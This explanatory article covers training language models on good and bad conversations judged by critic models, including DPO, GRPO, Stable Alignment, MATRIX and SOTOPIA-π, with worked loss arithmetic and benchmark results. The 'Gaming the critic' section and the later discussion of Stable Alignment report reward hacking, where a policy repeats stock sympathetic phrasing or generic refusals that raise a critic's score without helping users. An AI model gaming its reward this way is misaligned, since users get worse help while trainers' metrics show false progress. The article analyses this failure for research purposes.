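# Social learning in language models: training on good and bad conversations with critics that rank them

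## How a language model can learn from good and bad conversations

Social learning in language models is a loose name for training methods that improve a model by comparing conversations that went well with conversations that went badly. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Other language models usually rate, rank or comment on the conversations, and a training algorithm uses their output to adjust these probabilities, making some replies more likely and others less likely. Researchers have applied the idea to emotional support, negotiation, role-play and debate, and were still publishing new variants in the autumn of 2026.

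*Listening to the Echo* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who feels overwhelmed after a failed presentation. The model writes four replies to each such message. Suppose one offers stock sympathy (sorry to hear it, that must be hard), another acknowledges the work the user put in and asks what happened, a third lists tips for next time, and the last remarks that it was only a presentation. A second model plays the user and reacts to each reply. A third model sees all the replies and reactions together and ranks the replies. It might rank the acknowledgement first, then the stock sympathy, the tips, and the dismissive remark. Training then raises the probability of the top two replies and lowers that of the bottom two, with the strongest effect on the first and last. The next time someone writes in a similar state, the model is slightly more likely to acknowledge their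 effort and ask what happened, even though nobody wrote an ideal reply for it to learn from.

The model in training is the *policy*, reinforcement learning's word for whatever chooses the actions, which in a conversation are replies. A *critic* is a model that rates, ranks or comments on another model's conversations so that its output can serve in training, and the *judge* is the model whose verdict becomes the reward. In most systems one model does both jobs. The model that plays the other party is a *simulated user*. A better and a worse reply from the same starting point make a *contrast pair*. (Older reinforcement learning papers use "critic" for a different thing, a network that learns alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come.)

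### What "social learning" refers to

The term "social learning" comes from psychology, where Julian Rotter introduced it in the 1950s and Albert Bandura developed it. Earlier behaviourists had explained learning by trial and error, in which an animal repeats an action that was rewarded. According to *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023), Bandura added that the reward can be vicarious, meaning that the learner watches somebody else act and sees what that person gets for it. That person may demonstrate the behaviour live, describe it in words, or be a character in a book or film. The learner can then decide whether the behaviour is worth imitating. For example, a child who watches a sibling get scolded can learn not to do the same thing.

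*Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) defines social learning as any learning influenced by observing another individual or that individual's products. This includes ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to reproduce text that people wrote, as well as learning from human ratings and groups of agents working out a task together. The paper uses the psychologist Michael Tomasello's division into imitative, instructive and collaborative learning to sort these cases. The division helps, but the definition is still too broad to separate social learning from most of language modelling.

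*Social Learning* (Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google, proposes something far narrower under the same name. Several teacher models each hold private examples of a task, such as text messages that phone owners have labelled as spam or not spam. The student model has none. The teachers are not allowed to share their private examples, so they write instructions or made-up examples, and the student puts these into its prompt, the text it reads before answering. This worked well on some tasks. The student solved 63.7% of a set of school mathematics problems with sixteen made-up examples and 63.6% with sixteen real ones. But on one version of the spam task, it scored only 88.0% with made-up examples, compared with 96.5% with real ones.

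The proposal is inspired by Bandura and meant to protect privacy, but it has little in common with the critic-based methods. The student's weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) never change, there are no bad conversations to learn from, and no model ranks anything. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) uses "social learning" in yet another sense, for agents that train together as equals, with no designated teacher, and receive high rewards only for pro-social behaviour.

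Critic-based training fits Bandura's idea of social learning only in part. Training a model on other speakers' conversations, along with a record of how each was received, is close to vicarious reinforcement. When the model learns from four of its own replies to an upset user, it is learning by trial and error, and the process is social because another party reads the exchange and judges the replies.

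Researchers were training models on a conversation partner's reactions before today's language models existed. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) tested ten kinds of teacher feedback, from a bare yes or no to hints and corrections, on simple questions about who is in which room. Weston deliberately included wrong answers in the training data. When only a tenth of the answers were right and the teacher said yes or no, a model that copied every answer was 28% accurate, while one that copied only the rewarded answers was 92% accurate. Another model learned to predict the teacher's next remark and scored 98% or more, even when the teacher's words were the only signal. Weston's explanation is that a learner cannot predict whether the teacher will say "right" without knowing the right answer.

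### What every scheme has to supply

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the two main algorithms below, divides a training method into a source of data, a reward function and an algorithm that turns the reward into an update. For conversations, a slightly different division is more useful: where the conversations come from, how the method contrasts good ones with bad ones, and who judges them.

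The conversations may be a fixed collection written by people, the output of a stronger model, or attempts by the model being trained. Stable Alignment, for instance, takes them from a simulated society of language models. The choice of source can affect how much the model improves. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct mathematics answers sampled from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the current model throughout training. The two methods performed similarly at first, but sampling from the current model later gave clearly better results, presumably because a model that has changed no longer produces the same answers or mistakes as its earlier version. Dialogue adds another problem, since an old transcript cannot show how the user would have answered a new reply. This is the main reason so many systems use a simulated user.

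A training scheme can use the contrast between good and bad conversations by discarding the bad ones and copying the rest, by pairing a better reply with a worse one, or by ranking a whole group. In each case, the comparison is informative only if the starting point is the same. If the good conversation had a patient user and the bad one had a hostile user, training may reward the policy for having the easier user.

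The judge can be a person, a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons to score replies), or a general language model with written criteria. It can also be a program that checks a result without relying on anyone's opinion, and a result checked this way is called a *verified outcome*. The choice of judge is largely separate from the choice of training algorithm. For example, either of the methods that follow can use a critic's ranking of four replies.

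### Imitation, and learning from pairs

The simplest way to use good conversations is to train the model to copy them. Supervised fine-tuning takes a good reply and raises the probability of each of its tokens, given the conversation so far. Most pipelines begin this way. But trainers use the bad conversations only to decide what to leave out, and the method gives filler in a good reply the same weight as the sentence that helped.

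Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains on contrast pairs. Before it, the usual route had two stages: fit a reward model to people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward while a penalty kept it close to where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two stages can collapse into one. They start from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which holds that the chance of someone preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two replies' hidden rewards. Then they use a known result about the policy π′ that best trades reward r against drift from the starting model π₀:

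π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is a reply, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Turning the equation round gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β · log( π′(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which is hopelessly expensive to compute. But it is the same for two replies to the same x, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. (This is also why the two halves of a contrast pair need a common starting point, a requirement that becomes awkward once two conversations have drifted apart.) What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that involves only the policy π and the starting model. With y⁺ for the better reply and y⁻ for the worse:

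loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The method calculates how much more likely each reply has become since training began, then adjusts the policy to increase the better reply's figure relative to the worse reply's.

Suppose β is 1, to keep the arithmetic simple. At the start the policy and the starting model agree, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. If it does the reverse, σ gives 0.2 and the loss rises to 1.61. Each pair's weight in the update is one minus its σ value, so in this example a pair the policy has the wrong way round counts four times as much as a pair it has right. Rafailov's team found that a version without this weighting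 could make the model's output degenerate.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the DPO loss depends on how probable the better reply is relative to the worse one. The loss can therefore fall even when the better reply becomes less probable, as long as the worse reply's probability falls by a larger factor. DPO also receives no measure of how much better the better reply was, so the critic only has to pick the better of the two.

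### GRPO and the arithmetic of ranks

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, works on a group of replies. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, G of them, and the judge gives each a reward. The algorithm then computes each reply's *advantage*, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

advantage of reply i = ( rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G ) / standard deviation of r₁ … r_G

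Training makes every token in a reply more likely if the reply's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

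In the basic version, all the tokens of a reply share one advantage. If a reply has four kind sentences and one cruel one, training raises or lowers the probability of all five together. The same problem arises over a whole conversation, where deciding which turns deserve credit or blame for the result is called *credit assignment*.

The critic has only ranked the four replies to the upset user, so the algorithm has to turn ranks into rewards. A simple rule spaces the rewards evenly from 1 down to 0, which gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their average is 1/2. The squared distances from the average are 1/4, 1/36, 1/36 and 1/4. The mean of these is 5/36, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.373.

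| Place | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1/2 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 2/3 | +1/6 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | −1/2 | −1.34 |

The exact advantages depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes of GRPO in general. Statistics packages often divide the sum of squared distances by one less than the group's size, which shrinks the advantages to ±1.16 and ±0.39. The choice of highest and lowest rewards makes no difference. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) gives the best reply a reward of 1 and the worst −1, and the advantages are the same as in the table because normalisation cancels any shifting or stretching of all the rewards together.

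For the same reason, the advantages don't show whether the replies were any good. Suppose a counsellor would happily send any of the four replies in one group, while every reply in another group would make the user feel worse. The critic ranks each group from 1 to 4, so the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in both, and the best harmful reply gets the same +1.34 as the best helpful one. Scoring each reply separately doesn't fix this. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 out of ten produce the advantages in the table, and so do 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 7.03, 7.02, 7.01 and 7.00. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, stresses that GRPO reinforces a candidate only for beating its group's average.

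This is partly a strength, because a weak policy can start learning before it has produced an acceptable reply. If the critic ranks replies soundly, each round of training slightly raises the average that later replies must beat. But training makes the policy more likely to repeat the least bad reply in a poor group, and less likely to repeat a decent reply that happens to rank last. When rewards depend only on rank, the average reward in every group of four is 1/2 throughout training, so the reward curve cannot show whether the policy has improved, and anyone monitoring the training needs another measure.

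Ranks also discard how far apart the marks are. Suppose a critic honestly marked four replies 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 2. Used directly, these marks give advantages of about +0.61, +0.58, +0.54 and −1.73, which is sensible for three fine replies and one terrible one. If the marks are converted to ranks, the reply marked 8.8 gets an advantage of −0.45, even though its mark is only 0.2 below the best.

Discarding the distances between scores often loses little, because the distances are often unreliable. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models, which learn from people's choices of the better of two replies, are more reliable about which reply is better than about how much better it is. Its method scores the replies separately, keeps only their order, and assigns evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2. In a summarisation test with a model of 8 billion parameters, it needed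 only 100 training steps to match the validation reward that GRPO had at the end of its run. A language-model judge preferred GOPO's summaries from step 100 to GRPO's final ones 52% of the time, so the gain there was more in speed than in quality.

Separate scores also tend to cluster. When every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the advantages are all zero, a problem that *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) describes for agents that search the web. A critic that must put the whole group in order always produces a signal, and *RankBuffer* (2026) reports distinct advantage levels from rankings where separate scoring gave clusters. But four equally good replies still get advantages from +1.34 to −1.34, so the policy trains on a meaningless order as strongly as on a real one.

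### Gaming the critic

The explanation so far has assumed that the critic's ranking matches what the trainers care about. The reply with stock sympathy shows how that assumption can fail. Ye and colleagues describe how such a line, repeated over and over, can earn perfect scores from a critic that scores empathy against a fixed list of criteria, while the user feels disengaged. In their illustration, the critic gives the line 8.5 out of 10, but the user finds it robotic.

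If training uses that critic, the stock line ranks first whenever it is one of the four replies, and it receives the +1.34. The policy then produces it more often, and before long all four replies are variations on it. The scores are excellent, but the users are no better off. This is called *gaming the critic*, which means raising the critic's rating or rank without the improvement that the rating is meant to measure. It is a form of reward hacking, the general term for a system collecting its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Gaming can happen without a plan, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

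Ranking the group does not prevent this, because a critic that favours sympathetic phrases will rank replies containing them above the others, just as it would give them higher scores. Random mistakes by the critic push the policy in different directions and partly cancel over thousands of groups, but a consistent preference pushes it the same way every time. *OR Else* also cites work on a bias in GRPO's objective that can favour longer replies, so a policy that grows wordy may be responding to the critic's preferences or to that bias.

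A model has little room to game a score on arithmetic, because a program can check that 17 and 18 make 35, however persuasive the working is. Support conversations can't be checked this way. *Empathy-R1* (2025), a system for mental health support, is based on the observation that a message often has several valid replies. Bad replies also differ. Premature advice and a remark that belittles the user's feelings may earn the same low score, so the policy can't learn from the score alone which fault to correct. A reply's effect on the listener may also show only some turns later.

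Human judgement is also an unreliable reference. When Ye's team asked three master's students in relevant fields to compare pairs of replies, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic graders can differ on whether a change made a model better or worse. The same team fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to copy human-written support conversations, then ran it through two test suites. In one, GPT-4o played the person in distress and did the grading, and the overall score fell from 2.10 to 1.58 on a scale of 1 to 5. In the other, a smaller model built to grade emotional support did the grading, and the score rose from 1.27 to 1.97 on a scale of 0 to 4. Training a model to score well with the second grader could therefore reinforce habits that the first marked down.

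## Stable Alignment: training on ratings from a simulated society

Stable Alignment, a method from 2023, was an early attempt to combine simulated speakers, critics that rate and comment, and a loss that contrasts better replies with worse ones. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had groups of a hundred agents discuss contentious questions, then trained a smaller model on the recorded answers and ratings. They aimed for "social alignment", meaning answers that fit a society's established values.

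Liu and colleagues posted the first version in May 2023 and published the final one at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. The results are now dated. The main policy was LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and the team used the 2023 version of ChatGPT as its reference for good performance.

### A hundred agents on a grid

The simulation, called Sandbox, places 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. The team built three of these societies, each running on a different OpenAI model: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or GPT-4. The 9,662 questions came from a dataset that Anthropic released for training on human preferences. One example is how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

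When an agent receives a question, it first searches its memory for a similar one. If there is a close match, the old answer goes into the prompt to keep the agent's opinions consistent. The agent then writes a draft and shares it with other agents, only some of which are active in any given round. Each rates the draft from 1 to 7 for how well it fits shared social values, which the prompt defines as being harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, and gives a reason. In response to a separate prompt, each also gives an engagement rating, from 1 to 7, for how much it would like to keep talking to the agent. The agent rewrites its draft using the feedback and stores the new version in memory.

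Separate observer agents, which run on gpt-3.5-turbo and have no memory, rate both the draft and the revision for alignment and engagement. Their ratings go into the training data. The neighbours act as critics because their comments shape the answers, and the observers come closest to being judges. The simulation stops when the product of the alignment and engagement ratings no longer improves. Multiplying the two presumably discourages answers that are safe but dull.

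The agents in a simulated society vary less than the word "society" suggests. All hundred run on the same model, and the prompt for a draft gives each agent only its number and its past answers to similar questions. A high rating from an agent's neighbours is therefore largely the model's rating of its own output.

A later experiment shows how consensus among such agents can go wrong. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave each of 50 agents one of two opposed opinions. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what all the others thought, and asked for its view. With Gemma 3 27B and a question about gender self-identification and biological sex, groups that started evenly split always moved to the same side. When 45 of the 50 agents started on the other side, almost every group stayed there. On renewable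 energy against fossil fuels, the groups ended at the model's usual preference wherever they started. Over 60% of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the side where most of its agents started.

Those agents saw only the others' positions. The agents in Sandbox also read reasons, and an observer outside the group rates the result, so the finding may not fully apply to them. It still makes a draft's popularity with neighbouring agents only weak evidence that its values are good.

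### From the record to 169,000 training samples

The team turned the recorded interactions into three kinds of training sample, one for each stage. The sample counts come from the project's code page, agi-templar's *Stable Alignment*.

| Stage | Samples | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 48,800 | A question | The highest-rated answer, in preference to lower-rated ones |
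| Self-critique | 94,600 | A question and an answer, good or bad | Feedback on the answer |
| Realignment | 25,600 | A question with a bad answer attached | Feedback and a better answer |

Self-critique uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the other two stages use the contrastive loss described below. Self-critique comes before realignment because a model has to be able to write feedback before it can write feedback and a correction together. (In a preprint from July 2023, Liu and colleagues had instead put the neighbours' feedback into the realignment prompt and asked only for the corrected answer.)

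The team left LLaMA, the model being trained, out of the simulation to avoid model collapse. This is the decline in quality that can follow when a model trains on its own output. LLaMA therefore learns entirely from how other models' answers were received, much as in Bandura's vicarious reinforcement. The method is also distillation, which means training a small model on the output of larger ones, and much of the improvement could come from that alone.

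Training started from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It took about ten hours on eight GPUs, which was little compute even by 2023 standards.

### Contrastive Preference Optimization

The team calls its loss Contrastive Preference Optimization. (Comparative Policy Optimization, a different method, has the same abbreviation.) Each training batch holds four answers to one question, with their ratings. For each answer i, the supervised loss Jᵢ measures how improbable the policy finds that answer, so a low Jᵢ means that the policy would readily write it. With rᵢ for the rating, the full loss is:

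loss = J_best + λ · Σ max( J_best − Jᵢ + (r_best − rᵢ) · M, 0 )

The term J_best trains the model to imitate the highest-rated answer. The sum over the other answers adds a penalty whenever one of them is too probable compared with the best one. The required difference in probability depends on the gap between their ratings, multiplied by a margin factor M. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the imitation term.

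Suppose three answers have ratings of 6, 4 and 2, and the policy's losses on them are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.6. Let M and λ both be 0.2. The penalties are:

answer rated 4: 2.0 − 2.1 + (6 − 4) × 0.2 = 0.3

answer rated 2: 2.0 − 2.6 + (6 − 2) × 0.2 = 0.2

The two penalties add up to 0.5. Multiplying by λ gives 0.1, so the total loss is 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1. Under the policy, the worst answer is already much less likely than the best, with a gap of 0.6, but the ratings require a gap of 0.8. The middle answer needs a gap of only 0.4 and has 0.1. Once both gaps are wide enough, the penalties are zero and the policy is trained only to imitate the best answer.

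While both penalties are active, the update raises the best answer's probability with a weight of 1.4 (1 for imitation and 0.2 for each penalty) and lowers each of the others with a weight of 0.2. These weights don't depend on the ratings. A lower rating only makes training widen the gap between that answer's probability and the best answer's further before the penalty stops.

Unlike DPO or a ranking, this loss uses the distances between ratings to set its margins, so if the observers rate inconsistently, the margins will be inconsistent too.

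The published pseudocode differs slightly from the formula. It averages the penalties instead of adding them, which would make the total in the example 2.05. It also averages before replacing negative values with zero. If the policy's loss on the worst answer were 3.4, that answer's term would be −0.6, the average of the two terms would be −0.15, and the penalty would become zero. The middle answer would then go unpenalized because the policy had already moved so far from the worst one.

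The margin is also uncertain. An example command on the project's code page sets it to 10. If the code uses raw ratings, answers rated two points apart would need a loss gap of 20 to avoid a penalty. If it first divides the ratings by 7, for the seven-point scale, the required gap would still be about 2.9, so the penalty would rarely fall to zero.

The team recommends a λ of 0.2 and three lower-rated answers per batch. Larger values of either lowered the alignment ratings and made the text less fluent, as measured by how well another LLaMA model could predict it.

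### What the method achieved

The main test, HH, consists of 200 questions from the Anthropic collection that also supplied the simulation's questions, but the team kept the two sets separate. Human raters scored the answers from 1 to 10. An adversarial version attaches a bad answer to each question to test whether the model follows it. Moral Stories tests whether a model picks the moral action in a described situation, and TruthfulQA tests whether it picks the truth over a common falsehood.

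The competing methods all started from LLaMA 7B and could use the Sandbox data. TRLX is an open-source version of reinforcement learning with a reward model, Chain-of-Hindsight trains on feedback expressed in words, and RRHF trains the model to rank answers correctly.

| Method | HH | HH, adversarial | Moral Stories | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
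| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| TRLX | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Chain-of-Hindsight | 6.13 | 5.72 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critique | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
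| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The full method beat every rival in the table and came fairly close to ChatGPT, and it did the same on two further tests of moral judgement. Most of its lead on HH came from realignment, where the model learns to correct a bad answer. The loss function doesn't seem to have contributed much, since with the imitation stage alone, Stable Alignment scored about the same as RRHF and slightly below DPO on the ordinary HH questions.

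The adversarial result is less impressive than it looks, because realignment samples and adversarial test items have the same format, a question with a bad answer attached. Adding the realignment stage raised the adversarial score from 6.59 to 8.23, so the model clearly learned to handle that format. It may not cope as well with attacks in other forms, such as a long role-play that leads up to a harmful request. Stable Alignment and ChatGPT both scored higher on the adversarial questions than on the ordinary ones, perhaps because the attached answer makes it obvious what to avoid.

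In direct comparisons, crowdworkers judged Stable Alignment as good as or better than ChatGPT 66% of the time on the ordinary questions and 69% on the adversarial ones. A separate group of 206 people in the United States rated answers on seven-point scales. They gave Stable Alignment 5.52 for harmlessness, close to ChatGPT's 5.69 and well above the 4.25 for supervised fine-tuning. They also rated it more engaging than ChatGPT, at 4.68 against 4.15.

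These human ratings matter because the July preprint had relied on GPT-4 to grade the main benchmarks, and GPT-4 agents had produced 64,200 of the training samples. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that language-model judges favour student models trained on data from related models. The bias averaged 8.9% when the judge and the model that generated the data belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. To reduce such bias, Liu and colleagues used human annotators instead of GPT-4 for the head-to-head comparisons in the conference version.

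To test whether the society helped, the team also trained on data from simulations with a single agent, which had no neighbours to learn from. Alpaca's HH score rose from 5.49 to 7.35 with the full simulation and nearly as much, to 7.22, with one agent. The society mattered much more on a test with prompts designed to draw out toxic text, where the score rose from 10.6 to 13.7 with the full simulation but only to 11.5 with one agent. The comparison can't separate the effect of having many agents from the effect of revision, because the single agent couldn't revise its answers during the simulation.

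Models that were already well aligned gained little. Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn began at 7.33 on HH and reached only 7.55, while the smaller Bison went from 6.21 to 7.49. The training didn't reduce general knowledge, as LLaMA's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose slightly from 33.7 to 34.2.

### Whether recorded ratings prevent gaming

Liu and colleagues present the method as a remedy for reward gaming. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model keeps scoring the policy's new replies, so training can find and reinforce unusual ones that the reward model overrates. Stable Alignment collects all its ratings before the first update and scores no new replies during training, so a strange new reply gets no reward.

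This removes a danger that better reward models have not eliminated. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a new reward model on examples of the behaviours that a policy had exploited. A policy trained against the new model found mostly different exploits. Its reward kept rising while its score on a separate test rose and then fell.

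But the recorded ratings also contain the observers' errors, and the policy learns these from the loss. If the observers habitually give an extra point to answers that end with a long safety disclaimer, the policy learns to copy the disclaimer, and the wider margin pushes plainer answers further away. The policy doesn't have to search for this exploit, because the simulated agents have already written it. Offline training does restrict the range of exploits, since the ratings can directly reward only what some agent wrote.

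The simulation also optimises against a live scorer, by rewriting text instead of changing weights. Agents revise their answers to get better feedback, and the rounds continue until the ratings stop improving. The observer, ChatGPT, was itself trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it may have passed on preferences from its own reward model. When the team ran simulations using only agents that had not been trained with a reward model, the HH score barely changed, from 7.35 to 7.31. However, that comparison concerns the agents writing the answers, not the observers rating them.

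Later work found that policies can go wrong in much the same way without a live scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It used DPO and two related methods, one of which has a cut-off at zero much like the one in Contrastive Preference Optimization. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the team let the policies move further from their starting point, quality rose and then fell. With the loosest limits, the policies were best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

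Part of their explanation is that preference data constrain only the replies they contain. Suppose a question has three possible replies, A, B and C, and one annotator prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives A and B equal probability. A policy that writes each half the time achieves this, but so does one that always writes C, which nobody rated.

Contrastive Preference Optimization is better protected against this failure because its imitation term requires the highest-rated answer to be probable in absolute terms. A policy that always wrote C would have a very large loss. But the same term also makes the policy imitate the observers' favorite answers more closely, even when the observers were mistaken.

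The evidence on gaming in the original work is indirect. Human raters who had no part in training liked the finished model, which makes gross gaming unlikely. The training curves were also about as stable as those of supervised fine-tuning. The team also scored Stable Alignment with the reward model used to train TRLX, and Stable Alignment gained reward in fewer steps even though it never trained on that model's scores. This shows efficient learning, but policies can game reward models, so a high score doesn't rule out gaming. TRLX did badly with the human raters, and the team suggests that either a flawed reward model or unstable training was the cause but doesn't establish which.

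A direct test would be to track the observers' ratings and independent human ratings throughout training and check whether the observers' ratings keep rising after the human ratings stop rising. The team reported no such test.

Some of the model's habits suggest that it may have gamed its reward. In the July preprint, Liu and colleagues listed generic replies and the evasion of controversial questions among the typical results of reward gaming. In the appendix to the conference version, they acknowledge that Stable Alignment sometimes produces generic answers, which they attribute partly to LLaMA's small size. They also want future models to work out the intent behind a request before refusing it. All three of their sample answers to questions about taking money from a bank begin "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide". This doesn't prove gaming, since refusing to help with a robbery is correct,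 but a policy that had learned a formula the observers liked would give much the same answers.

### MATRIX: one model playing every part

Within a year, another team reported better results from a simulation without ratings. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a single unaligned model simulate the consequences of its own answers. Given a request and the model's first answer, their system, MATRIX, creates up to four roles for people and objects that the answer would affect. The same model plays every role and also acts as a moderator, which rejects impossible actions and decides what information each role receives. After at most twelve interactions, the model reads a summary of what happened, criticises its first answer and rewrites it. The team then trained the model on the rewritten answers and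 the simulated scenes with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Pang and colleagues compared a 30-billion-parameter model trained with MATRIX to Stable Alignment, using GPT-4 as the judge. On 100 questions from the Anthropic data, MATRIX won 80% of the comparisons and lost 4%. On three sets of harmful requests, it won between 73% and 80%. In 875 human ratings, people also preferred a 13-billion-parameter version to GPT-4 on a safety test, a striking but narrow result for early 2024.

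MATRIX trains only on good answers, so its win is evidence that a policy doesn't need bad examples in its loss. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two systems also differ in their data and simulations. MATRIX still uses bad first answers, since the model must simulate their consequences before it can write better ones.

Stable Alignment trains on single questions and answers, so credit assignment across turns never arises. Liu and colleagues call longer dialogues a natural next step. According to the survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), Wang and colleagues took that step by training agents to reach their goals in conversations between characters with different social roles.

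## SOTOPIA-π and segment-level preference training: from copying good conversations to contrasting them with bad ones

One weak offer early in a negotiation can spoil the conversation even if every other line is fine. SOTOPIA-π and segment-level DPO, two methods that came after Stable Alignment, train on whole conversations and differ mainly in how they handle failed ones. Both use SOTOPIA, a role-play environment that *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls the most authoritative benchmark of social intelligence.

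### Two characters with private goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) puts two agents in a shared scene and gives each a private goal. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100 and another person is interested. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90.

GPT-4 wrote the 90 scenarios and 40 character profiles, and the researchers checked the scenarios by hand. Each profile gives a job, a personality, values and a secret. Friends can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. The characters take turns, and on each turn they can speak, gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave. The conversation ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns.

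A judge then scores each character on seven dimensions. The last column of the table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores when language models played the characters.

| Dimension | Range | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0.71 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 0.45 |
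| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important | 0.33 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether its ties and reputation gained or suffered | 0.56 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost | 0.62 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept its secret | 0.22 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws | 0.33 |

The overall score is the average of the seven scores, so it can't go above 40/7, or about 5.7. Characters earn no points for keeping secrets or obeying rules, because Zhou's team treats both as the minimum.

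GPT-4 was most reliable on goal completion, so that dimension was the natural choice for later training. But when GPT-4 disagreed with the human raters, it tended to give the higher score. The comparison also covered only models that had not been trained on GPT-4's scores.

People did better than GPT-4 on the hard tasks, averaging 6.15 for goal completion when they played each other, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 when it played people. Some of GPT-4's mistakes were simple. As a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened at that price, after which the price could only go up. A human buyer opened at $400 and often closed below GPT-4's target. The rest of GPT-4's haggling may have been good, but it had already lost the goal with its first bid.

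### SOTOPIA-π: copy what GPT-4 rated highly

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a training method. GPT-4 first writes new tasks from short prompts. For example, "travel without food" became a story about two friends on a road trip with nothing to eat, where one wants to keep going and the other wants to find a town. None of the training tasks appear in the test.

Each round of training uses 100 tasks, and two agents play each task ten times with different pairs of characters. GPT-4 scores every conversation for goal completion and the training keeps the best ones. There are two versions:

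- In *behaviour cloning*, GPT-4 plays both characters and the policy learns to imitate it.
- In *self-reinforcement*, the policy plays both characters and learns to imitate its own best conversations.

Self-reinforcement keeps the top two conversations out of ten for each task. Behaviour cloning also keeps the top two for each character, and adds lower-ranked conversations if both characters scored above a cut-off based on average scores. A fixed pass mark for self-reinforcement worked badly because some tasks are much harder than others. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with each turn as a separate example.

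The policy was Mistral-7B, a small open model. Before training, it scored 5.07 for goal completion across all 90 test scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as its partner and GPT-4 as the judge. Self-reinforcement alone raised this to 5.83, and behaviour cloning alone raised it to 7.27. Behaviour cloning followed by self-reinforcement raised it to 7.62, the same score GPT-4 received when it played the same role. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell only slightly, from 49.2 to 48.6.

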